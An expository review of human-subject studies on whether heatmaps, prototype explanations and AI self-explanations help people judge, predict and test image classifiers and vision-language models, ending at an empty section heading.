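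Every question was about the same photo as the explanation. A student could answer all ten correctly and still not know whether the network would recognise a different goldfinch behind a branch. The graphs help people understand one decision in detail, but nobody has tested whether reading many of them would reveal a general weakness, as explanations did when they showed a wolf classifier relying on snow.

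### Newer vision models

The networks whose outputs people predicted in these photo experiments all date from 2014 or 2015. Studies with newer vision models are rare. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have shown heatmaps to people without machine-learning training and then asked them to predict a vision transformer's labels or a multimodal chat model's answers.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports the closest experiment, a small study of DINO, a newer network that learns from photos without labels. The 21 initial participants studied two patterns in the network's internal values, one that responded to leafless branches and one to water. They saw five photos with scores for how strongly the pattern appeared in each part, then filled in the scores for ten more. This tests whether people can recognise what a pattern stands for, but not whether they can predict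 a label, which depends on many patterns at once.

Other recent studies use different tasks. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), non-experts saw three image classifiers make the same five decisions with different explanations, then chose the classifier they thought would be most accurate on other photos. The researchers had selected photos for which the more accurate classifiers had more reasonable explanations, so people could succeed by choosing the classifier whose explanations looked most sensible. That strategy would have misled them in the study by Bhusal and colleagues, where people trusted the heatmaps of the less accurate classifiers more. In *ShapBPT* (2026), 20 people ranked four kinds of heatmap by how helpful they seemed, which measures only preference.

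*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests prediction with human participants, but for language models that explain their own behavior in words. Poché and colleagues note that human prediction studies are hard to scale up. Chat models make these studies harder to design because they answer in free text, so someone has to decide which answers count as the same.

Until someone runs these experiments, the fox task is probably a better guide to large general-purpose models than the husky task. These models' remaining errors are less likely to share one visible cause, so a few heatmaps are less likely to reveal a rule. The husky result may still apply when someone adapts a pretrained model with a small set of their own photos. If a designer photographs every mug on the same wooden desk, the model may learn to identify mugs by the desk, and a heatmap could make that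 easy to see.

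## Experiments on judging whether a model is right and what it can do

Some experiments show people a model's answers with explanations and ask which answers are right, or which abilities the model has. They study the situation of someone using a vision app, who sees the answer first and has to decide whether to believe it. In a prediction test, by contrast, people say what a model will answer before they see its output.

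### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, ran 19 experiments online with 50 people each. On average, participants put their own experience with machine learning between having heard of it and knowing the basics. They judged answers about ImageNet photos or photos of 200 bird species, with one of four kinds of explanation:

- Grad-CAM heatmaps mark the regions that contributed to a label.
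- BagNet heatmaps come from a network that examines small regions of the photo separately. It makes a heatmap for each label, adds up the values and chooses the label with the highest total.
- ProtoPNet compares parts of the photo with ten prototypes for each species.
- ProtoTree arranges prototypes in a decision tree. At each step, the network checks whether a prototype appears in the photo, and it follows the matching branch until it reaches a species.

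In the agreement task, participants saw one answer with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the answer was right. In the distinction task, they saw four possible answers for the same photo, each with its own explanation, and chose the right one. The researchers hid the label names in both tasks so that participants could not choose an answer just by recognising the object.

| Explanation and photos | Believed the answer when it was right | Believed the answer when it was wrong | Chose the right option of four when the model was right | Chose the right option of four when the model was wrong |
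|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | Not tested |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | Not tested |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 38.4% | 26.0% |

On average, participants believed 60% of the wrong answers. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias and conclude that explanations lead people to trust even wrong answers. But every participant saw explanations, because an answer with neither a name nor an explanation would have given them nothing to judge. Participants may therefore have trusted the model even without explanations. In the 2022 experiment by Yang and colleagues, people who saw no heatmaps expected the model to be right in 73% of cases.

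In the distinction task, participants chose the right option out of four about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They did much worse when the right label was among the options but the model preferred another. With Grad-CAM on birds, their score fell from 71.2% to 26.4%.

Participants also picked the option they thought the model had chosen, and their answers help to explain the fall. With Grad-CAM, 53.6% of these picks were correct for the birds that the model got wrong, twice the share of correct picks for the true species. Participants could thus learn something from the heatmaps about which label the model preferred, but this doesn't help a user catch its mistakes. Telling participants what each ImageNet photo showed did not help them find the matching Grad-CAM heatmap. When the model was right, they succeeded 49.2% of the time, about the same as the 51.2% without this information.

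ProtoTree's low score is harder to compare with the others because participants made only the last two decisions in the tree themselves. The full tree had 511 decision points, which overwhelmed people in pilot tests. Participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly, so their difficulty was probably with the prototypes. Their ratings of how closely a prototype resembled part of the photo had almost no correlation with the network's similarity scores (0.06, where 1 would be perfect agreement), and a prototype is little use to someone who can't see the resemblance. In the Merlin interviews, which Kim also led, most users preferred prototypes, so the explanations people like best may not be the ones that help them spot errors.

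Participants in HIVE also valued explanations. To choose a model without explanations over one with them, they wanted it to be 6.2% more accurate on average for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk uses such as driving.

The researchers hid the names, so these results apply less to people looking at everyday objects than to a beginner using a bird app. The beginner learns hardly anything from the name of an unfamiliar wren.

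### Looking for a missing ability

Someone who can spot a wrong answer may still not know what caused it. To test whether people can identify a model's weakness, researchers need a model whose weakness they already know. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) created such a model by removing colour.

The researchers used three visual question answering systems that take an image and a question and return a short answer with a one-sentence reason. For half of the questions, they secretly gave the system a greyscale copy of the image, while participants always saw the original in colour. They kept only questions that the system answered correctly in colour and wrongly in greyscale, so they could attribute each greyscale error to the missing colour, and participants had a specific fault to find.

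Half of the 160 participants saw only the answers, while the rest also saw the explanations. Each person judged 32 answers and, after each one, rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the system recognised colours, shapes and materials, understood the scene, and was competent overall. The table shows the published results averaged across systems and image collections.

| Rated ability | Greyscale, answer only | Greyscale, with explanation | Colour, answer only | Colour, with explanation |
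|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 1.7 | 2.2 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Shapes | 2.2 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Materials | 1.9 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| General scene | 2.0 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Overall competence | 1.7 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 4.3 |

Explanations raised every rating for the greyscale answers, including the one for colours. If the explanations had exposed the fault, the rating for colours would have stayed low while the others rose.

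The higher ratings for shapes may have been partly justified, since a greyscale image still shows shapes. Both groups rated colours lowest of the four specific abilities, so on average they got the order right. Explanations widened the gap between colours and the other three abilities only slightly, from about 0.3 to 0.4 points. Participants may have picked up a clue from the questions, because 59 of the 64 questions about computer-generated scenes contained colour words.

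The explanations hid the fault by mentioning colours that the system had not received. Asked what season a photo showed, one system answered "summer" for the colour version and "fall" for the greyscale version. Its explanation for "fall" was that the trees were green and the grass was dry, probably because it had learned that trees are usually green. In another case, a system repeated the word "yellow" from the question.

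Participants marked 88% of the greyscale answers as incorrect when they saw no explanation and 90% when they saw one, and they gave the explanations low ratings for how well they fitted the images. Yet they rated the systems' abilities higher when a wrong answer came with an explanation.

Sieker and colleagues conclude that explanations make a system seem more competent regardless of its performance, but their results support this only for wrong answers. When a system had the colour image and answered correctly, explanations slightly lowered its rating for overall competence, mainly because one of the systems gave poor explanations.

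A more serious objection is that participants had no single system to learn about. The researchers mixed answers from different systems, with and without colour, so that people would not get used to one pattern. As a result, what looked like one AI recognised colours in half of the cases. Participants also never saw the questions that a system could answer without colour. Seeing them might have let participants work out the fault by elimination.

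Participants also could not ask their own questions, whereas someone with a phone could photograph a red apple and a green one and ask for the colour of each. The experiment shows that people learn little about an ability the model lacks from a single answer with an explanation, but it does not show whether they would find the fault by testing one system themselves.

Another approach is to check the explanation before showing it to the user. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) proposes scores for how faithful an explanation is to the image and how well it rules out other answers. People who were shown these scores were better at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones, especially when the scores were put into words rather than numbers. But such a check might not catch a lucky guess like "the trees are green", which can be true of the photo even if the model didn't detect the colour.

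### How sensible-looking explanations affect perceived accuracy

Explanations can also change how often people think a model is right. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, tested this with 60 students and a simulated classifier of cats and dogs. The researchers chose which answers would be wrong and drew the explanations by hand as red boxes, so they could vary the quality of the explanations without changing the classifier's accuracy.

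One group of students saw boxes around features such as eyes, ears and paws, another saw boxes around the background or plain patches of fur, and a third saw no boxes. Everyone reviewed 40 photos with the classifier's labels, of which either 95% or 70% were right. They then predicted whether the classifier would label each of 50 new photos correctly, and afterward estimated its accuracy as a percentage.

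Students who had seen the meaningless boxes expected significantly fewer correct answers on the new photos than students who had seen sensible boxes or no boxes. The sensible boxes did not make the classifier seem more accurate than showing no boxes did. The final estimates showed a similar pattern, but the difference between meaningless and sensible boxes was no longer significant. With only ten students in each combination of accuracy and explanation, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from sensible boxes.

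Everyone could check the cat and dog labels by looking at the photos, which may be why sensible explanations did not inflate the estimates. People who can't check the answers have less evidence to judge by. The groups with boxes had to rate how well the boxes explained the label after every photo, which may have made bad boxes more memorable than they would be in an app.

Nourani and colleagues treat the lower expectations as underestimates, which is correct if the new photos resemble the old ones. But a classifier that recognises cats by the trees behind them might well fail indoors, so a student who saw those boxes could have had good reason to doubt it. Because the classifier was simulated, there is no way to know how it would have done on new photos. Heatmaps highlighting the snow were a useful warning about the husky classifier, but in the study by Bhusal and colleagues, people trusted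 the classifiers that were less accurate on normal images more. How sensible a highlighted region looks is therefore an unreliable guide to accuracy.

### How people's confidence in their understanding changes

Two experiments looked more closely at felt understanding. Neither used images, so they can only suggest what might happen with heatmaps.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, showed people a table of loan applications with an AI's estimate of each borrower's risk of failing to repay. Colours showed how much each detail, such as credit history, had raised or lowered the estimate. Forty people took part in supervised video sessions and 107 others worked alone online. Participants rated their understanding of the AI from 1 to 7 after each stage.

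| Stage | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the estimates without explanations | Not included | 4.33 |
| Explored the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Wrote down how the AI worked | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answered eight questions about its predictions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Saw their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The ratings fell when participants saw their results and, in the supervised sessions, also when they had to write an explanation. Answering the questions did not lower the ratings. Online participants' final ratings were lower than those they gave before seeing any explanations.

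Chromik and colleagues see this as an illusion of explanatory depth. In the original research, people thought they understood how everyday things such as bicycles work until they had to explain them.

Participants answered about 2.9 of the eight questions correctly in the supervised sessions and 2.7 online, compared with 1.9 expected from guessing. Most questions asked them to choose one of five ranges of risk, so a near miss counted as wrong. Their answers were closer to the AI's than guesses would have been, so they had learned something. Some may have become too pessimistic after seeing their scores.

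HIVE found a similar but smaller drop with images. Participants rated their understanding at 3.8 on average after the task, close to "good", and at 3.5 after seeing how they had done. Ratings that researchers collect right after showing an explanation are therefore probably too high.

A person can also read an explanation correctly and then conclude too much from it. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, gave 200 people explanations of two simple models that estimated the risk of a chronic disease. The explanations were completely accurate, so any misreading came from the reader. For each explanation, participants marked two statements "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to decide only one of them.

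One type of explanation was a chart of how the predicted risk changed with two of a person's measurements, such as blood sugar and weight relative to height, and 85% of participants correctly judged a statement about what it showed. Many also thought the chart showed that those two measurements mattered more than the others, which it did not. Across the four types of explanation, the highest rate of recognising that an explanation did not settle whether a statement was true was 39%. The published regression implies roughly 20–27% for the other three types, less than the 33% expected from guessing. This may be partly because participants were reluctant to choose "cannot infer", which can feel like giving up.

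People most often overinterpreted the two types of explanation they understood best. For two of the four types, people who overinterpreted the explanation were significantly more confident than those who recognised its limits. Heatmaps are also easy to read, so people may overinterpret them too, for example by taking red on a mug's handle to mean that its shape mattered.

### Whether a model's account of itself matches its behaviour

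Users can ask a chat model how it reached an answer or what it needs to see. The reply helps them predict the model's behavior only if it matches what the model does. Several studies from 2026 tested whether such replies match the model's behavior, some with images and others only with text.

Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When to Call an Apple Red*, used line drawings with part of the object coloured in. They asked five vision-language models, which take images and reply in text, how much of an object must be red for it to count as red, and then what colour the object in the drawing was. For objects with a typical colour, GPT-5-mini's answers contradicted its stated threshold in nearly 60% of cases. In one case, it gave a threshold of 50% and described the apple as mostly white, but still answered "red".

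When a drawing of such an object contained no colour, four of the five models still named a colour in 15–25% of cases, as with the green trees in the greyscale photo. The models' judgements were much closer to people's for plain shapes, which have no typical colour.

The 173 people in the same study did not follow their stated rules exactly either. Those who stated a rule before seeing the drawings said on average that 60% of the object had to be coloured, but their actual threshold was about 33%. Nemitz and colleagues attribute this to people's known tendency to overestimate how much of an area is coloured. The models' answers also departed from their stated rules, even though their estimates of the coloured area were accurate.

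Models also underestimate how much missing information would change their answers. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tested ten vision-language models. In one task, a model received either a film's plot summary or its poster, named the film's genres, and predicted what it would answer if it had both. It then received the missing item and answered again. The typical model predicted that its answer would change for 9.6% of films, but it changed for 70.1%. Across all models and tasks, the predicted change was too small in 78 of 80 settings, and no answers changed in the other two.

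The instructions may have encouraged this by telling models to repeat their answer if the missing item would add nothing. When Javadov and colleagues removed that instruction for two of the models, the typical predicted rate for films rose from 10.3% to 32.0%, still well below the actual rate. On the film task, models warned that they lacked information in only 13.9% of the cases where their answer later changed, so users can't assume a photo shows enough just because the model gives no warning.

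*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes a test that edits the part of an image cited in a model's explanation. If the stated reason is true, the model's answer and explanation should respond to the edit. All the models tested, including strong commercial ones, often failed to respond consistently. A phone user can try a simple version of this test. If a chat model's explanation for recognising a mug is its handle, the user can cover the handle and ask again.

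With text, there is better evidence that models' explanations are useful, at least to other models. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 language models make decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Other language models then predicted what each model would decide in a similar case, both with and without its explanation. If $A_0$ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ their accuracy with it, the score is

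$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

The score, called normalized simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. For example, a rise from 75% to 80% gives (0.80 − 0.75)/(1 − 0.75), or 20%. The models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that a model's explanations draw on some information about the model that outsiders lack.

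However, for 5% to 15% of explanations, all five predictors made the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men rather than swerve into four women, and said it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

One inconsistency of this kind is weak evidence that an explanation was false. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on language models, points out that a model can give different answers to identical input. A tester therefore needs to ask more than once, as with the repeated photos of the same water bottle.

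People may also benefit less from these explanations than other models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, first without and then with its explanation of a related answer. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Some explanations led people away from a correct prediction. One participant read that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and wrongly predicted that it would call police work dangerous.

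## Misconceptions that hands-on testing corrects or strengthens

A model's descriptions of itself are unreliable, so users mostly have to learn its limits by trying it out. Testing corrects some false beliefs within minutes, but others survive or grow stronger because the photos people usually take would give much the same results whether those beliefs were true or false.

The table lists seven common beliefs. "Human studies" means researchers observed people holding, gaining or losing the belief or something close to it. "Inference" means the verdict follows from how models behave and how people tend to test things.

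| Belief | Usual effect of testing | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The model can name anything | Reveals wrong names but not the missing label | Human studies, a few cases |
| A high confidence score means the answer is right | Strengthens it | Human studies of how people read scores; inference for everyday photos |
| The highlighted region is the reason | Strengthens it | Human studies |
| The model looks only at the object | Strengthens it, unless an error draws attention to the surroundings | Mostly inference |
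| The model recognises objects by shape, as people do | Corrects it only slightly | Human studies |
| One odd photo reveals a general rule | Strengthens it | Human studies of reasoning without vision models |
| Limits found in one model hold for others | Leaves it untouched | Inference |

### The model can name anything

Someone who photographs an object that isn't on MobileNet's label list sees a wrong name, which corrects any belief that the model is always right. But users can't tell from the wrong name that the right label is missing, so they may blame the photo, as the designer did with the cooking pot. They can check whether the label exists in seconds by searching the list.

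The belief that a model can name anything is closer to the truth for chat models, which have no fixed list of labels, but they still recognise some things much better than others. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of 16 vision-language models that described Western concepts well and concepts from Asia and Africa poorly. Someone who tests such a model on the contents of a European kitchen would see few of these failures and would probably become more convinced that it can name anything.

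Users can copy the test that Vo and colleagues used to check whether a model recognises something. They asked "Is the plant in the image" followed by the right name, then repeated the question with three wrong names of the same kind. The model passed only if it answered yes to the right name and no to the three wrong ones. The wrong names are needed because some models tend to answer yes to whatever the question suggests. A model that answered at random would pass one time in 16. In one example, a model answered that a palace in Shenyang was in Beijing, and the check showed that it had mistaken the building for the Forbidden City. The test works only if the user already knows the right name.

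### A high confidence score means the answer is right

A model is well calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right, so that about 90 of every 100 answers with a score of 90% are correct. The softmax formula doesn't ensure this. Calibration also depends on what people photograph. Suppose a model is right on 95% of its high-scoring answers when the object is on its label list, but a fifth of a user's high-scoring photos show objects that aren't on it. The model gets all of those wrong, so only 76% of its high-scoring answers are right (0.8 × 0.95).

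Tests on ordinary objects tend to hide the model's high-scoring errors. The model labeled Jill's remote control correctly with 100% confidence, and other common household objects will probably give similar results. Even if one in ten high-scoring answers were wrong, a user would still see ten right answers in a row about a third of the time. It takes 59 right answers in a row to be 95% sure that the error rate is below 5%. A quicker test is to photograph things that aren't on the label list and check how high the scores are.

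People can misread a model's results on images unlike its training images. In the LAPEX study, confident labels for such images seem to have raised many participants' trust, when they should have been a warning that high scores can be meaningless.

Chat models normally show no confidence percentage, so users can judge confidence only by the tone of the answer. Vo and colleagues cite two studies in which that tone would have misled users. In one, models rarely flagged degraded medical images as poor, even when asked to, and went on to give inaccurate diagnoses. In the other, models gave overconfident wrong answers about degraded charts. A user can check for the same problem by photographing a familiar object out of focus and seeing whether the model mentions the blur.

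### The highlighted region is the reason

A heatmap shows where the evidence for a label was in an image, but not what that evidence was. Users rarely discover this limitation through more testing, because each new heatmap that falls on the object seems to support what they already think. The best evidence from human participants comes from the cat and horse experiment by Alqaraawi and colleagues. Heatmaps greatly changed participants' beliefs about which cues the classifier used, but nobody checked whether the new beliefs were true.

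Researchers can make the same mistake. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) compared how people and VGG16, a classifier from 2014, pick the odd one out of three objects. The study used 4.7 million human choices covering 1,854 objects and another 20 million choices simulated from the network's internal values. From each set of choices, a program extracted about 70 properties, called dimensions, that predict which objects go together. People then named the network's dimensions, using labels such as "round" or "food-related".

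Three standard checks suggested that the names were right. Heatmaps highlighted relevant parts of the photos, artificial images designed to score highly on a dimension looked as expected, and editing a photo's colour, shape or background mostly changed the scores as predicted. Then the researchers compared each dimension with its closest human counterpart. Some photos of animals scored very low on the network's "animal" dimension, while cages and mesh scored high. In the Max Planck Society's *Does AI perceive and make sense of the world the same way humans do?*, Mahner says that standard techniques would have missed this. The heatmaps and artificial images showed what produced high scores on the dimension, but the problem was revealed by animal photos with low scores.

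Networks that predict equally well can also produce different heatmaps. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained ten versions each of several pretrained networks to predict how authentic people would find AI-generated pictures. Heatmaps from versions of the same network usually agreed, but heatmaps from different networks agreed only weakly, even when the networks predicted the ratings about equally well. The amount of disagreement may be different for networks that classify objects. Still, someone who uses one app sees the same kind of heatmap every time and could easily mistake that consistency for proof that the highlighted region matters to any model.

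Covering the highlighted region is a better test than collecting more heatmaps. If the label survives, the model did not need that region.

### The model looks only at the object

Classifiers learn from whole photos, so they can learn to treat anything that regularly appears beside an object as evidence for its label. The researchers who planted faults in a bird classifier used this effect by training it on woodpecker photos that all included cacti. Cages may appear in VGG16's "animal" dimension for a similar reason, since many photos of captive animals include bars or mesh, but Mahner and colleagues did not test that explanation.

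Background isn't always necessary for recognising an object, however. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed five conventional vision networks 51 upright objects with no background. Four of the networks chose the right name every time and the fifth made one mistake. The test was easy, because the networks had only two names to choose from and the researchers had picked objects that another network could recognise, but it shows that strong networks can recognise many objects without a background. How much the background matters depends on the model, the label and the training photos.

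A person testing a phone app at home will usually photograph the mug in the kitchen and the toothbrush in the bathroom. If the labels are right, nothing suggests that the room contributed to them. Even the practitioners who looked for the planted faults rarely questioned correct answers, so non-experts are unlikely to do better, although nobody has measured this directly. People are more likely to notice the surroundings after an error, as when Jill blamed the cables next to her hair clip. The simplest way to check whether the room contributed to a correct label is to photograph the object again in another room.

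### The model recognises objects by shape, as people do

A popular correction to this belief is that classifiers rely on texture instead. It comes from an experiment in which Geirhos and colleagues showed people and networks artificial pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. People mostly named the object that matched the shape, while networks mostly named the one that matched the texture.

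Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the pictures were unfair because the texture often filled the background as well as the object and included fragments of shape and colour. People also answered by clicking icons that showed outlines, which may have made them more likely to choose by shape.

Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time from ordinary photos and measured how much accuracy remained. Smoothing the surfaces left a ResNet-50 with basic training at 80% of its original accuracy. Cutting each photo into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, which destroys the overall outline, left 83%. A 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up the shapes of parts, left 28%, compared with 76% for people. The network depended heavily on the shapes of parts, such as an ear or a handle, and much less on the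 outline of the whole object.

The comparison between texture and shape is somewhat uneven because, by the researchers' own measures, smoothing left about half of the texture information, while shuffling with the finer grid left less than a fifth of the shape information. This difference may explain part of the gap between 80% and 28%. But the network failed on most of the shuffled photos even though their texture was intact, so texture alone was not enough.

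Training made a large difference. A ResNet-50 trained with newer methods kept 62% of its accuracy with the finer grid. Small MobileNet networks still depended strongly on the shapes of parts, so this finding is relevant to phone apps.

People and networks also use different properties to judge whether objects are similar. In Mahner and colleagues' study, people relied mostly on meaning, such as whether something is food, while VGG16 relied mostly on visual properties or a mixture of the two. Four other networks showed the same tendency. It was weaker in CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. VGG16 and CLIP are older models, and the task was judging similarity rather than naming objects, so we can't infer from the result how often a classifier will be wrong. But it does suggest why wrong labels can look absurd to people, who know that a chair and a plunger are unrelated.

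Experiments by Bos, Glasgow and colleagues suggest that funny errors of this kind do not correct the belief. People who saw a classifier's answers over many trials still tended to assume that it saw images as they did. A user can laugh at one strange label and still expect the model to see the next photo the way they do.

### Assessing the design students' theories

Ada concluded from her suitcase photos that the model "doesn't seem to understand perspective". The closest test of that claim is the study by Ollikka and colleagues, which included the upright pictures and 96 pictures of the same objects in unusual poses. With unlimited viewing time, people chose the correct name from two options for 98.9% of the unusual poses. The best of the five conventional networks scored 70.1%, compared with 50% for guessing.

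The researchers had deliberately included 45 poses that another network, EfficientNet, got wrong, so the figure understates how well networks do on random poses. On the poses that EfficientNet got right, the best of the five networks scored 82%. In an earlier study, EfficientNet had failed on 14.5% of random poses, and it recognised six objects in all 180 poses the researchers tried.

Ada's theory is therefore a useful warning but too strong as a general claim. Classifiers of that period did fail more often at unusual angles, but a network that could not cope with any change of view would be unable to recognise most objects in random poses. The side of an upright suitcase is also a fairly ordinary view. And because MobileNet has no label for suitcases, Ada was comparing how well related labels fitted the front and the side, not whether the model recognised a suitcase from both.

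She thought the sports shoe's colours had made the model treat its upper and lower parts as two objects, but MobileNet never divides a photo into objects. The colours may still have affected the result by changing which patterns the network detected.

Jill's theory is more consistent with how MobileNet works. The network averages its feature maps over the whole photo, so a cable that resembles a snorkel's tube adds to the score for "snorkel" even if the hair clip is the intended subject. Her explanation is possible, but she didn't test it. Sam's watch experiments fit the evidence on the shapes of parts, because the digits on the screen and the loop of the strap are both local shapes, but it doesn't show which mattered more in his photos.

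Ada's claim holds for only some newer models, because failing to name an object from an odd angle is no longer a limit that all vision models share. Ollikka and colleagues tested several chat models from 2024, and one of them, Gemini 1.5 Flash, named 97.7% of the rotated objects correctly, almost as many as people did. The versions of GPT-4 and Claude in the same test did clearly worse on rotated objects than on upright ones.

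Understanding how an object has turned is harder. In *Rotated, but How Far?*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave 12 vision-language models pairs of photos of products on a turntable.

| Question about two photos of one object | Average of 12 models | GPT-5.4 | People | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the rotation small, medium or large? | 40.5% | 53.1% | 88.9% | 33.3% |
| Was it less than, equal to or more than 90°? | 37.9% | 40.3% | 93.3% | 33.3% |

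Yet the models could tell whether the object had turned at all in 87.8% of cases, and GPT-5.4 in 97.9%. When Wang and colleagues asked three open models to choose the exact angle, at least nine in ten answers were 0°, 90° or 180°. The same three angles dominated even after the researchers removed the pictures, so the answers largely didn't depend on what the pictures showed. A simple program that read the models' internal values judged the rough size of the turn better than the models did, so those values contained more information about the rotation than the answers.

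*Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) reports a related gap in models that could read text in both an upright and a rotated image. Their accuracy fell to near zero when they had to predict from the upright image alone what the rotated one would show.

A user who turns a suitcase around and asks a chat model what it is may get the right answer every time. That corrects the old belief about viewpoint, but it could also lead the user to believe, wrongly, that the model can judge how far the suitcase has turned. The user would discover this weakness only by asking about the rotation itself.

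### One odd photo reveals a general rule

People also draw general rules from too few cases outside of vision apps. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule. The students tried to discover it by proposing other sets of three numbers, and Wason told them whether each one followed the rule. They were supposed to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident.

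The rule was that the numbers increased. Six students got it right the first time, 22 announced a wrong rule, and one never announced any. The most common wrong rule was that the numbers went up in twos. A student who believed this might try 6, 8, 10 and then 20, 22, 24, and hear each time that the numbers fit.

Students who were wrong had tried 3.7 sets on average before announcing a rule, while those who were right had tried eight. For 18 of the 22 who were wrong, the reason they gave for their first set became at least part of the rule. In more than half of cases, the next set students tried after hearing that a rule was wrong still fitted that rule. Wason had asked them to use as few sets as possible, which may have encouraged them to stop early. People playing with a phone app get no such instruction, but they aren't required to keep testing either.

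Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, reinterpreted this behaviour as a positive test strategy, which means testing the cases where one expects something to happen. The strategy often works well, and using it doesn't necessarily mean avoiding evidence against one's hypothesis. It misled Wason's students because their rule was narrower than his, so every set that fitted theirs also fitted his.

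Sam's smartwatch is a similar case. Suppose the model recognises the watch on anything that holds the strap in a loop, but a user believes it needs to see an arm. The model will recognise the watch in every photo taken on an arm, so only a photo without one can reveal the mistake. Sam therefore learned more from trying the watch on a bottle than he would have from more photos of his wrist.

In other situations, a positive test is the better choice. Let $t$ be the share of photos that the model mislabels, and suppose that a user's rule predicts errors on the same share of photos. Let $z^+$ be the chance that a photo the rule expects to fail comes out right, and $z^-$ the chance that a photo it expects to succeed comes out wrong. Either result contradicts the rule. Klayman and Ha show that

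$$z^+ = z^- \times \frac{1-t}{t}$$

If the model is wrong less than half the time, $z^+$ is larger than $z^-$. Suppose a user with Ada's theory takes 100 photos with the following results.

| | Mislabelled | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 30 side views | 15 | 15 |
| 70 other views | 15 | 55 |

Half of side views (15/30) contradict the rule "side views fail", compared with 21% of other views (15/70). She would therefore find out faster that the rule isn't strict by photographing more things from the side, where she expects failure.

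However, Klayman and Ha's basic analysis concerns strict rules, while most of the useful rules about classifiers concern rates. In this example, the model does fail more often on side views (50%) than on other views (21%). The user needs both rows of the table to learn this, because she can conclude little from five failures in ten side views until she knows how often the model fails on other views.

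Users also tend to photograph what they expect to work, or to retake a failed photo until it succeeds, although the published student cases don't show how common this is. Both habits fill the right-hand column of the table and leave the left one nearly empty. Changing several things at once is also a problem, and it is hard to avoid with real objects, as with Sam's watch.

A small change in wording can help people find a rule. Klayman and Ha describe a 1980 experiment by Tweney and colleagues that repeated Wason's task but labeled the numbers "DAX" or "MED" instead of saying whether they fit the rule. People found the rule much more often because they looked for a rule for each label. A testing app could ask users for two rules, one for when the model succeeds and one for when it fails. It is unknown whether this would help with a classifier's errors, which are much less regular.

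### How first impressions shape later beliefs

The order in which users see a model's successes and failures also matters. In *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2022), 110 students used a program that searched 30 cooking videos for actions and objects. They spent about 20 minutes using it to check whether the cooks were following a set of kitchen rules. Four of the rules involved things the program detected well, such as carrots, and four involved things it detected badly, such as pineapples. Everyone received the same rules, but about half started with those the program handled well and the others with those it handled badly.

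Students who saw the program's strengths first made more mistakes on the rules, apparently because they relied on the program too much. Students who saw its weaknesses first made fewer mistakes but later underestimated how well it detected the things it was good at, and they were less sure of their estimates. The order made no significant difference to estimates of the weaknesses, and it accounted for only about 6% of the variation in mistakes and in estimates of the strengths, so most of the variation had other sources.

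Half of the students also saw explanations, including the video segments the program had used and its confidence in each detected item. Afterwards, all the students predicted whether the program would match each of 12 still images to a search. Those who had seen explanations were more confident, but they predicted 59.9% correctly, compared with 60.1% for those who hadn't. Nourani and colleagues call these scores barely better than guessing. With about 55 students in each group, the scores are too far above 50% to be luck, but they amount to only about one more correct prediction in 12 than guessing would give.

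For a phone app, this suggests that users could check the model's answers too little after a demonstration full of impressive results, or dismiss abilities it has after one full of failures. Nourani and colleagues suggest starting mostly with strengths and including some errors with fuller explanations. Their experiment did not test that order, and it measured beliefs right after a short session, so weeks of ordinary use might weaken the effect.

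### Limits found in one model hold for others

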